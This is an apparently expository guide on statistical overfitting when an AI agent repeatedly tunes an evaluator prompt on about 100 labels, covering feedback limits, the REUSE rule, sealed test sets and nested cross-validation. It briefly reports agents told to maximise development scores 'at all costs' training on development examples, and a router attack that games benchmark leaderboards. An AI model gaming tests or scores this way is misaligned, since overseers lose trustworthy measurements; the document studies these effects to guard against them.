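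The other weakness is that an entrant can use multiple accounts. An entrant with M accounts has M separate records to learn from, and the number of labels needed grows in proportion to M. If every submission comes from a new account, the Ladder is no better than an ordinary leaderboard. A team that restarts its loop ten times on the same labels, and lets each new agent read the old logs, is much like an entrant with ten accounts.

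### One bit per round

The simplest mechanism reports only whether a submission beat the best score so far, not the score itself. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tests it with AI agents that write and revise code for training models. A program scores each submission on the development set and tells the agent only "improved" or "not improved". Before the run, the team sets a maximum number of submissions and a maximum number of improvements, and the run ends when it reaches either one.

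The guarantee comes from counting histories separately for each improvement. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. With T submissions in all, the other j − 1 improvements up to the j-th can fall in C(T−1, j−1) ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. That number takes the place of N in the margin formula, and the 5% risk is divided equally among the permitted improvements. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements. Their smallest development sets had 5,000 examples, and the last column recalculates the margins for 100:

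| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin with 5,000 labels | Margin with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 points | 16.8 points |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 3.9 points | 27.8 points |
| Seventh | about 14 million | 4.7 points | 33.2 points |

With 5,000 labels, a team can often show that a later version is really better than an early one, but with 100 it can't. Bertran and colleagues also give a sharper formula for accuracies far from 50%, which roughly halves the margins at 94% accuracy with 5,000 labels. Even with that formula, an evaluator that scores 90% on 100 labels at its seventh improvement could have a true accuracy of about 60%, well below the original prompt's 80%.

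Bertran and colleagues found no detectable loss in performance when they hid the scores from the agents. They tested eight datasets, including census records, film reviews, photographs and human preferences between chatbot answers. On all eight, agents that received one bit per submission did as well on held-out data as agents that saw every score, or slightly better. On the five classification datasets, development and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, within the guaranteed margins.

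The agents that saw full scores didn't overfit either, so the experiment shows that limiting feedback to one bit loses little, but not that it prevents overfitting. The development sets were also large, and the agents were choosing between quite different training methods, whose effects were big enough to detect with one bit. Late edits to a prompt have much smaller effects, so in principle the proposer could learn more from the size of a change in score. On 100 labels, though, rises of one and three points are both within about one standard error of zero, so the customer-support agent would lose little real information if the loop hid the number.

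One-bit feedback is also compatible with the evidence that proposers need detailed comments, because the useful comments in the experiments by Lumer and colleagues were about training tasks. A loop can give the agent everything about the training examples and only one bit about the development set.

Giving the proposer only one bit per round hides the scores, which prevents it from combining many small chance gains, as in the majority-vote attack. But the loop can still commit lucky edits if it keeps any edit that raises the score, so it also needs a stricter acceptance rule.

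### Describing the winner in a few words

Bertran and colleagues also limited the information passed on after the search. After an agent had searched with full scores, a second language model read the log and described the winning method in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent received that description and the training data, but no development data, code or log, and tried to reproduce the result. In one language-modelling run, the description included the network's size, the optimiser and the batch size.

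The fresh agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 improvements. Without a description, it only matched the search's first attempt, so the few words contained useful information. A message that short can hold few facts about individual development examples, so most of the gain must have come from methods that work in general.

They then tried to make the test fail by giving agents the development examples and telling them to maximise the development score at all costs. Some agents trained their models on those examples. At 38 of 102 improvements, the development score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Fresh agents with descriptions of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of these 38 scores. They also failed on 6 of the other 64, so the test's false-alarm rate was about 9%.

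This overfitting was blatant, and the test may be worse at detecting the slow kind, in which a loop keeps one lucky edit after another. The formal guarantee is also weak. It covers the fresh agent's model, not the original, and a 32-token message drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives a margin of about 20 points even with 5,000 labels. The idea could still serve as a quick check on evaluators. Someone could summarise the tuned prompt in two sentences, have a fresh agent write a new prompt from the summary and the training examples, and score it on the development set. If most of the gain disappears, it probably depended on details of the old prompt, which would then deserve a closer look. The customer-support team would need to see a large drop to be sure, because its scores are so noisy.

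### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Researchers have reused some public benchmarks for years, with full scores and no protection of this kind, and the results have mostly held up. Bertran and colleagues describe two large studies of such reuse, both from 2019. In the first, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models scored noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. If researchers had been overfitting the old sets, later models should have lost much of their lead on the new ones. In the second, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

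Blum and Hardt suggest an explanation. If researchers use the benchmark only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder by hand, and the small differences that a leaderboard reveals have little effect on what they try next. The similarity between models, which Mania and colleagues measured, probably also reduces overfitting. A test set is harder to overfit when each question has many possible labels, according to work by Feldman, Frostig and Hardt that Bertran and colleagues cite.

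Much of this protection is missing when an agent tunes an evaluator. The labels usually have only two classes, pass and fail. An agent that keeps any increase in score responds to a difference of a single verdict rather than waiting for a convincing improvement. The public benchmarks also had thousands of labels, and prompt experiments with very small development sets, such as Hu and Tang's, had large gaps. The benchmarks' good record is a reason to doubt the worst-case bounds, but it isn't evidence that 100 labels can stay reliable through 50 rounds.

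### Feedback on several criteria

The Ladder protects a leaderboard because it reveals new information only when a submission sets a record, and records become rare. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several scores, because a submission can then be the best in many different ways.

Suppose the incumbent evaluator catches 80% of failures and passes 80% of good conversations. One candidate gets 90% and 65%, and another gets 65% and 90%. If the loop reports only new records on the balanced average, the agent sees neither candidate's scores, because both average 77.5% and the incumbent averages 80%. If the loop reports every version that is best under some weighting of the two rates, the agent sees both pairs of scores.

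Allouah and Duchi studied how many labels a benchmark needs to track the best score under every weighting of its criteria as the number of submissions k grows. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of labels needed grows with log k, as it does for a single score. Once the number of criteria reaches a large enough multiple of log k, the number of labels needed grows with √k, as it does when entrants see every score. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. The √k growth remains even if the benchmark reveals no scores and only shows which submission is approximately the best under each weighting.

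They also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. The attack builds "routers", which send each question to one of two existing models at random. It submits thousands of them, keeps those that did well according to the feedback, and combines them by majority vote into a final router. In one version, the attacker saw a router's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. In the other, the attacker saw only new records on the overall score. A "false winner" is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The gap is the 90th percentile, over 250 trials, of the largest error in the published best score:

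| Benchmark | Gap with task scores | Gap with overall records only | False winners with task scores | False winners with overall records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |

None of the final routers ranked first on the held-out questions. Requiring a minimum improvement before revealing anything helped, and it helped more with a single score. On HELM Capabilities, with a half-point minimum, the rate of false winners was still 67% with task scores, compared with 8% with overall records.

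Nobody develops models this way, and the attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. At least for benchmarks with many scores, though, their result undermines the explanation that benchmarks stay reliable because people respond only to clear improvements.

Loops that tune evaluators often report several scores, such as the two error rates, kappa, and accuracy for each type of conversation. The team can use all of these in the decision without showing them to the agent by fixing a rule in advance, such as "higher accuracy, and no more missed failures", and returning only whether the candidate passed. Telling the agent which part of the rule failed gives three possible answers per round instead of two, which raises the worst-case margin for 50 rounds on 100 labels from 44 points to 54.

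### REUSE

REUSE, a method Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, limits what the proposer learns from the development set to which candidate, if any, the loop kept. The proposer can learn from other data without restriction. REUSE compares each candidate with the incumbent using a strict paired sign test and divides one error budget among all the comparisons that could arise under any history.

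Suppose the loop has reached round t with p changes kept so far and K candidates per round. The p kept changes could have come in any C(t−1, p) sets of rounds, and each could have been any of K candidates, so there are C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories. Each leads to its own incumbent and its own K new candidates. REUSE gives each comparison an allowance of

δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

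where α is the total risk, such as 5%. The factors t(t+1) and (p+1)(p+2) spread the budget over rounds and over numbers of kept changes, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … adds up to 1. The rest divides it among histories and candidates. The allowances for all possible comparisons therefore add up to no more than α.

REUSE gives a stronger guarantee than an ordinary paired test or PACE. With probability at least 95%, every change kept in the whole run is a real improvement on the population, no matter how the proposer uses the decisions it receives. REUSE also uses part of each allowance to set a lower limit on the size of the improvement. The team can add up these limits to get a figure that the total gain almost certainly exceeds. The proposer isn't given this figure during the search.

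Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other rules in the forest-classification loop described earlier. These are the results with 2,000 evaluation examples:

| Rule | Changes kept per run | False commits in 30 runs | True gain | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest increase | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Paired test at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 0.31 points |
| Paired test, Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
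| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

REUSE matched the best final gain with about a quarter as many changes and no false commits. With 10,000 examples, the gains were again equal, at 7.19 points, and REUSE again made no false commits. The false commits therefore did almost no harm to accuracy on this task. REUSE's advantage is that the team can trust the log and has fewer useless changes to maintain.

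With 2,000 examples, the gain from REUSE also varied about three times as much between runs as the gain from the simple rule (standard errors of 0.26 and 0.08 points). A team that runs the loop once is therefore more likely to get a poor result with REUSE.

REUSE did much better than the Bonferroni rule, although its guarantee covers more. It probably did better because it uses much of its budget early, when large improvements are easiest to find. If it tests eight candidates in the first round and uses half of each allowance for the sign test, it requires a p-value below about 0.0008, while the Bonferroni rule requires 0.00003 in every round. The experiment also favoured a method that hides feedback, because the proposer could learn from 20,000 other labelled examples and the loop had another 50,000 for fitting the classifiers. A team whose only labels are the 100 in its development set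 does not have this extra data.

The strictness increases quickly. This table gives the number of wins that a candidate needs if it has no losses, for a 5% budget, one candidate per round and half of each allowance spent on the sign test:

| | No changes kept so far | One kept | Two kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8 | – | – |
| Round 10 | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| Round 50 | 18 | 25 | 31 |

For example, in round 10, after two kept changes, the allowance is 0.05/(110 × 12 × 36), or about one in a million. Half of that is about one in two million, and a worthless edit has a one in 2.1 million chance of winning 21 out of 21.

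The customer-support evaluator could never meet that requirement. It starts with 20 wrong verdicts, so even a perfect candidate can have only 20 wins. The first kept change must fix at least eight more verdicts than it breaks, and the second at least 11 more. After two kept changes, the evaluator would have at most one mistake left on the development set, and REUSE could not keep a third change, even a perfect one.

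Dividing the budget differently would not remove the problem. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of similar rules, the requirement must grow at a comparable rate, or an adaptive proposer will eventually get a false commit accepted. More labels do help. By their formula, an edit that changes 10% of verdicts and improves accuracy by 5 points needs about 1,200 labels to have a good chance of passing in round 10 after two kept changes.

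The team can also test on the development set less often. Only candidates that reach it count as rounds, so the agent can do its trial and error on training examples and submit the few prompts that look best. If it submits three and the loop rejects the first two, the third needs ten wins and no losses, which would still mean correcting half of the evaluator's mistakes without adding any.

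## Keeping a separate test set honest

Stricter acceptance rules and limited feedback reduce the inflation in a development score, but with 100 labels they can't make it a fair measure of the final evaluator. The customer-support team needs other labels for that, and they stay fair only if they influence none of its decisions. A workable procedure, from the first label to the final report, is:

1. Label a few dozen conversations to settle the grading rules, and put them in the training set.
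2. Sort the remaining conversations into groups of near-copies, and assign each whole group to one set.
3. Have the expert label the test conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdicts.
4. Store the test set where the agent can't read it, behind a script that scores a prompt.
5. Run the loop on the training and development sets.
6. Freeze the final prompt, the model and its settings. Write down the metric, the number of runs and the planned comparison.
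7. Run the original and final prompts on the test set.
8. Report the counts, their uncertainty, the development score, the number of rounds and every earlier use of the test set.

### Splitting the labels

Support conversations often include near-copies. One customer may write three times about the same refund, and an outage may produce dozens of almost identical complaints. If near-copies are split between the development and test sets, an exception written for a development conversation also fixes its near-copy in the test set. Suppose 10 of 45 test conversations have near-copies in the development set, and the tuned evaluator gets all 10 right but only 28 of the other 35. It scores 84% on the test set, although it is 80% accurate on new conversations.

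The team can prevent this by keeping conversations that share a customer, incident or source document in the same set, much as Lumer and colleagues did with news topics. If the evaluator will grade future conversations, the most recent groups make the best test set because they are most like the conversations it will grade.

Each labelled example should also stay in the set it was first assigned to. If a team reshuffled its labels each time it restarted the loop, examples that had guided earlier edits would end up in the test set. *CALICO* (2026) describes a system for labelling text according to written definitions. The system splits the labelled examples deterministically, so rerunning the split gives the same three sets. It also searches the final prompt for development and test examples copied word for word. A match proves a leak, but the search misses paraphrases and rules written to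 fit one example.

A random test set contains few examples of the rarer class. If 15% of conversations are failures, a test set of 45 has about seven, and the team would have to label about 330 to get 50. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* suggests running an evaluator on unlabelled data and giving the expert the likely failures to label first. This works well for training and development sets, but it would bias a test set. If an evaluator catches only 70% of failures and the team fills the test set with failures it caught, that evaluator will appear to catch 100%. It is safer to find extra test failures through something unrelated to the evaluator, such as customer complaints, though these may not be typical failures either.

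A test set with equal numbers of passes and failures gives good estimates of both error rates, but overall accuracy on it needs reweighting by the proportions of passes and failures in real use. An evaluator that catches 90% of failures and passes 80% of good conversations is 85% accurate on a balanced set. If only 15% of real conversations are failures, its accuracy in use is 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.80, or 81.5%.

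### Sealing the test set and fixing the comparison

Making a file read-only stops an agent from changing the labels but not from reading them, so the test set belongs on an account or machine that the agent can't access. A script there accepts a prompt, runs the evaluator and returns only the totals, such as 41 of 50 failures caught and 44 of 50 good conversations passed. The script should record the date, the exact prompt and the result, and block any further run that a person hasn't approved.

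Copies of the test labels may survive in places that are easy to overlook, such as the expert's spreadsheet or old versions of the project's files. Many teams also log every call to a language model, and those logs would contain the test conversations and the evaluator's critiques. Someone who has read the test conversations can also leak information by writing the agent's instructions. If the script returned one bit instead of totals, each run would reveal less, but using the result to guide the next edit would still make the test set a development set.

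The team chooses the metric before opening the test set because several are plausible. If it calculates accuracy, kappa, balanced accuracy and both error rates, then reports whichever improved most, it has selected a lucky result without changing the prompt.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) applied a rule of this kind to prompts that check AI-written clinical notes. It used 20 consultations to decide which changes to accept and held out another 47. In two of the three tuning campaigns, gains of five to seven points on the 20 consultations did not appear on the 47. The last campaign saved a new prompt only if it beat the original on the main measure on held-out data. After 30 rounds and 15 accepted changes, the held-out score had changed by −2.3 points for one prompt and +0.4 for the other. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, and the campaign saved no new prompt.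 The first campaign used a looser rule, and the prompt it saved raised false alarms 21.9% of the time on new data.

The number of runs matters because the original prompt's score on the same held-out pairs varied from 0.531 to 0.649 between runs. A single run of each prompt could show a gain of almost 12 points from the model's randomness alone. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, provided the team chooses the number of runs beforehand. A paired test on the held-out examples would also be stricter than a rule that only requires the new prompt to score higher.

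### What uses up a test set

A test set is no longer an independent check once its results have influenced the prompt, the labels or the choice of what to report. How much harm this does depends on how the team used the results.

Choosing between finalists by their test scores inflates the winning score relatively little. If two equally good prompts differ on 10% of verdicts, the one that scores higher on 45 test labels looks about 2 points better than it is, while the score's standard error is 6 points. With five such finalists, the inflation is about 4 points.

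Reading the test errors and then editing the prompt is worse. Writing exceptions for five of the nine mistakes could raise the score from 36 out of 45 (80%) to 41 (91%) with almost no real improvement.

Changing the labels after seeing the evaluator's verdicts can raise agreement even though the evaluator hasn't changed, as in the earlier example of an expert persuaded by its explanations. If the test labels prove unreliable, the expert should regrade the whole set without seeing the verdicts, and the team should report the results under both the old and new labels.

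The team might also keep testing until it gets a score it likes. Suppose the team requires a score of at least 85% to release an evaluator, but every version the loop produces is really 80% accurate. Each version has about an 18% chance of passing by luck on a test of 45 labels. If the team tests five versions, each on 45 fresh labels, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. A version that passes scores 88% on average. Fresh labels don't prevent this selection, so the report has to include the failed attempts.

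*When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) is a good example of how to disclose that test data was used in development. It used an automated search to write prompts for classifying medical text, and scored the candidates on 100 labelled examples from the test split, none of which appeared in a prompt. The project later switched to validation data for development, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't restore held-out status for prompts already selected. The other test examples could still give a fair score if nothing else had used them.

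After looking at the test set in this way, the team should report what it ran and what it changed afterwards, move the used test set into the development set and label a new test set. The larger development set also makes the loop's decisions more reliable. *AI Evals* likewise advises repeating development with a new, untouched test set if the evaluator has overfitted. *Validate Evaluator*, a version of the advice written for AI agents, recommends new development data instead, which isn't enough if the next final score will come from the old test set. A team that can't get new labels can still publish the result, but should call it a development score.

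### How many test labels

Suppose the final evaluator catches 18 of the 20 failures in its test set. The usual formula, 90% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. For an observed rate p on n examples, with z = 1.96, it is

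(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, this gives 70% to 97%. More failures narrow the interval slowly:

| Failures in the test set | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |

*Validate Evaluator*, the version of Husain's advice that requires fewer labels, recommends about 100, half of them failures. Putting 40% of these in the test set leaves 20 failures to test on. The instructions set a target of more than 90% on each class and a minimum of 80%, but 20 failures are too few to distinguish the two reliably. An evaluator that really catches 80% of failures will catch 18 or more out of 20 about one time in five.

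*AI Evals* suggests 100 to 200 labels, which isn't always enough to follow its advice to have 30 to 50 of each class in both the development and test sets. If each of those sets gets 45% of the labels, even 30 of each class requires at least 133 labels. With 200 labels, the test set has about 45 failures, and the interval for a 90% rate measured on them is still about 18 points wide.

These sizes also limit how well a team can detect overfitting. Suppose the evaluator scored 89% in development but is really 80% accurate, and gets 36 of 45 test conversations right. The interval is 66% to 89%, so the team can't rule out the development score. With 72 of 90 right, the interval is 71% to 87%, and the team can be fairly confident that the development score was too high. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* sets aside 25% of the labels for the test, which would be only 25 out of 100.

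Comparing two prompts takes more labels still. Suppose the final prompt changes 10% of the original's verdicts and is 5 points more accurate. The number of labels that gives a two-sided 5% test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement is approximately

(1.96√0.10 + 0.84√(0.10 − 0.05²))² / 0.05² = 310

Here 1.96 sets the 5% error rate and 0.84 the 80% chance of detection. If 40 to 45% of all labels go into the test set, the team would need about 690 to 780 labels in total. With 45 test labels, the prompts would disagree on four or five conversations, but a significant result requires at least six disagreements, all in the new prompt's favour. A test set this small would detect a 5-point improvement about one time in 20.

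Husain and Shankar's sample sizes are therefore reasonable for checking whether an evaluator is badly wrong, but too small to establish a 90% detection rate or to show that one round of tuning made a modest improvement.

The team can compare two frozen prompts with about a tenth of the labels. Only the conversations on which the prompts disagree show which is better, and the team can find those without labels. It can run both prompts on 310 new, unlabelled conversations and have the expert label only the 31 or so on which they disagree, without knowing which prompt gave which verdict. This measures the difference in accuracy but not the accuracy of either prompt, because the prompts may agree on many wrong verdicts.

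### Nested cross-validation

If the team has only 100 labels, setting aside 45 for a test leaves only 55 for development. Cross-validation is the usual way to get more out of scarce labels in machine learning. It divides them into, say, five folds of 20, trains a model on four folds, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used for scoring once. The average of the five scores is the cross-validated score.

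Cross-validation holds each fold out of training, but it doesn't correct for choosing among prompts. A fixed prompt isn't trained on anything, so its average over the five folds is its score on all 100 labels. If the team has 50 unrelated prompts that are each 80% accurate, the one with the best cross-validated score will still appear to be about 89% accurate, because all five folds were used to choose it.

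Cawley and Talbot described the same problem for ordinary models in 2010. Choosing a model's settings by cross-validated score overfits that score, and they found the resulting bias could be as large as the differences between learning methods. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), which presents a tool for scientific machine learning, cites later evidence that this bias grows with the number of settings tried and is worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds.

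Nested cross-validation repeats the whole search inside each training portion. For the customer-support evaluator, it would work as follows:

1. Set aside one fold of 20 conversations.
2. Run the entire loop on the other 80, starting from the original prompt, with a new agent that has never seen the 20 or any results on them.
3. Score the prompt that the loop produces once on the 20.
4. Do the same for the other four folds, and average the five scores.

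If no edit ever helps, this average will be about 80%, because each prompt is scored on a fold that did not influence it. Near-copies still need to stay in the same fold. The person who designs the loop also must not study the 100 labels, or all five runs will share whatever that person learned.

The five runs produce five different prompts, so the nested score measures the loop rather than any single prompt. To get the prompt it will use, the team runs the loop a sixth time on all 100 labels and takes the nested score as an estimate of how well prompts from the loop do. That estimate has a standard error of at least about 4 points, and the sixth prompt could be unusually good or bad. The six runs cost roughly six times as much as one.

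*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) argues that nested cross-validation offers less for prompts than for trained models, because the language model stays fixed and gives the same answers on every fold. This is true for a fixed list of prompts, but an agent that rewrites a prompt in response to scores will produce different prompts from different folds, much as training produces different models. Nested cross-validation is therefore useful for evaluating the agent's rewriting process.

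The guide recommends a simpler plan for everyone else. Researchers explore freely on 10 to 20% of the labels, compare a frozen list of candidates on 40 to 60%, and evaluate the winner on the remaining 20 to 30%. They may not edit any prompt after seeing the comparison. A keep-or-revert loop breaks this rule in every round, but a team could run the loop on the exploration labels and submit only a few finalists for comparison. The best of three unrelated, equally good finalists looks about 0.85 standard errors too good, compared with 2.25 for the best of 50. But this leaves the loop very few labels to work with.

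Nested and ordinary cross-validation sometimes give similar scores. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained classifiers to tell from a language model's internal activity whether its answer was correct, and kept related examples in the same outer fold. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect classification, the classifiers for Qwen2-7B scored 0.910 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.905 with nested. For GPT-2-Large, the ordinary score was lower, at 0.761 compared with 0.788. However, the ordinary version used one fixed setting and the nested version chose among only ten, so there was little chance of choosing a setting that scored well by luck. That chance is much greater in a loop that writes 50 new prompts.

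### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues' method, SIREN, also separates choosing from scoring, but only after the search is over, so it never has to rerun the search. Zhang and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Freeze a shortlist of prompts from the finished search, and take a pool of labelled questions that the search didn't use.
2. Divide the pool at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on one half, and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
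4. Score every prompt on the other half, and average those scores using the weights.
5. Repeat this for ten random divisions, and average the results.

If prompt k has accuracy s_k on the first half, its weight is proportional to e^(s_k/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best prompt. The main experiments set τ to 1. Since accuracies lie between 0 and 1, the weights are then nearly equal. For example, two prompts that score 90% and 80% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. SIREN therefore estimates roughly the average accuracy of the shortlisted prompts. A smaller τ would bring the estimate closer to the best prompt's accuracy.

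The method uses weights because a strict choice between two nearly tied prompts can flip when only a few questions change, and the method's uncertainty formula doesn't account for those flips. In simulations with two prompts, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time under a strict choice, and 93.7 to 96.0% of the time with weights.

On the maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, Zhang and colleagues asked whether each method could tell if tuning had beaten the default prompt. They tried 11 models with four search budgets, which makes 44 cases for each subject and search method. The table gives the number of correct answers:

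| Subject and search method | Reporting the best score | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Maths, DSPy | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

This comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value came from SIREN's own weighting of the shortlist. When the researchers instead compared each method with fresh data for the rule it represents, the two did about equally well. Both got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases, with average errors of 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. So most of SIREN's apparent advantage comes from estimating a different quantity. A team that will deploy the top prompt needs to know that prompt's quality, and the shortlist's average quality may be several points lower.

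SIREN is more useful for comparing systems that had different amounts of tuning. Zhang and colleagues simulated two equally accurate systems, scored on 500 questions. When each reported the best of three candidates, the first appeared better 48% of the time. When the first had 50 candidates and the second still had three, the first appeared better 94% of the time. SIREN never ranked one above the other, but this was partly because it does so only when their 95% intervals don't overlap, which is a much stricter standard than a higher score.

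The customer-support team would still have to label more conversations to use SIREN, because it requires a pool that wasn't used in the search. Running it on the 100 development labels would leave all the inflation from the 50 rounds in the score.

### When the cases change

An untouched test set can still go out of date, because it measures accuracy only on the kinds of conversations it contains. AutoRefine's recalibrated judge, for example, did better on recent code changes and worse on older ones. Kleinkop and colleagues call the problem judge drift, in which a fixed judge agrees less with the human standard as the cases change, even if the model behind it stays the same. Their system, PromptOps, monitors a judge's errors and updates its prompt as human feedback arrives.

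They tested it on e-commerce conversations in German and English that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Each run fed 500 conversation turns to the judge in order, and PromptOps could update the prompt after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. To simulate drift, they abruptly changed the mix of human ratings after item 214. The table covers one of three types of stream and shows how much smaller the judge's average error was than if the original prompt had never been updated. SIMBA is a method that adds rules and worked examples to the prompt.

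| Judge and update method | Just before the change | Just after it | After the next update | After the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, Rubric Synthesis | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA plus worked examples | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemma 4, Rubric Synthesis | 59% | −11% | 16% | 39% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |

Before the change, the updated prompts had at least halved the error. Just after it, both Rubric Synthesis prompts did worse than the original prompt. By the end, all four updated prompts beat the original again, but by less than before. Each figure is a median of only three streams, so small differences between methods mean little. Kleinkop and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with prompts having specialised in the earlier cases, though the experiment doesn't establish overfitting as the cause.

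PromptOps saves labels by reusing feedback, but this may have slowed the recovery, because after a change old feedback can lead it to select a prompt for conversations that no longer arrive. By default, each update trains on the cases that arrived since the previous update and uses the previous update's training cases as its development set. The update after item 265 therefore trained on items 164 to 265 but chose its prompt using items 96 to 163, all from before the change. In another type of stream, GPT-5.4-nano with Rubric Synthesis had an error 78% larger than the original prompt's just after the change and 106% larger after that update. It recovered only after the final update, whose development set included about 50 newer cases.

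PromptOps can also update the prompt when recent errors exceed a threshold, instead of on a schedule. With a window of 20 cases and a low threshold, this reduced the average error over the whole stream from 0.59 to 0.49 points for GEPA and from 0.53 to 0.47 for Rubric Synthesis, but it required more frequent updates. With such a trigger, comparing errors before and after an update can make the update look more effective than it was. A batch of 20 may have high error partly by chance, and the next batch will then usually have lower error even if the prompt stays the same. A fair comparison tests the old and new prompts on the same new cases.

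Those cases need fresh labels at every recalibration. The old test set may no longer resemble current conversations, and any labels moved from it into the development set have helped choose the new prompt. Even a test set kept out of development becomes less reliable if the team uses it to approve each update. After 12 monthly updates, each adopted only if it beats the current prompt on the same 45 labels, the team has run 12 rounds of a keep-or-revert loop on those labels.

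In its experiment, PromptOps scored every conversation with the current prompt before any update could learn from it, so each new label served first as a test and later as development data. A company can do the same in batches. It can freeze the current and recalibrated prompts, draw new conversations, have the expert label them, and score both prompts before adding the batch to the development set. However, the experiment had human ratings for every case immediately, and a company will have far fewer.

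*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* recommends repeating the human review regularly and whenever something important changes, such as the model. *AI Evals* suggests reading at least 100 fresh records in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. This reading is meant to find new kinds of failure, but it can also supply test labels if the expert records a verdict before seeing the evaluator's. The weekly records are too few to measure anything on their own. If five of them are failures and the evaluator catches four, the 95% interval for the share it catches runs from 38% to 96%. If the team picks the weekly records for looking unusual, as *AI Evals* suggests, they are also unsuitable for a test, so the test labels should come from a random part of the sample.

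Scores from successive test sets aren't directly comparable, because one batch may be harder than another. If the evaluator scores 86% in March and 81% in June, either the evaluator or the conversations may have changed. Testing the March prompt and model version on the June labels helps to separate the two. If that evaluator also scores 81%, the June conversations are probably harder or the expert's standard has changed, and the recalibration has made no difference that the test can detect.
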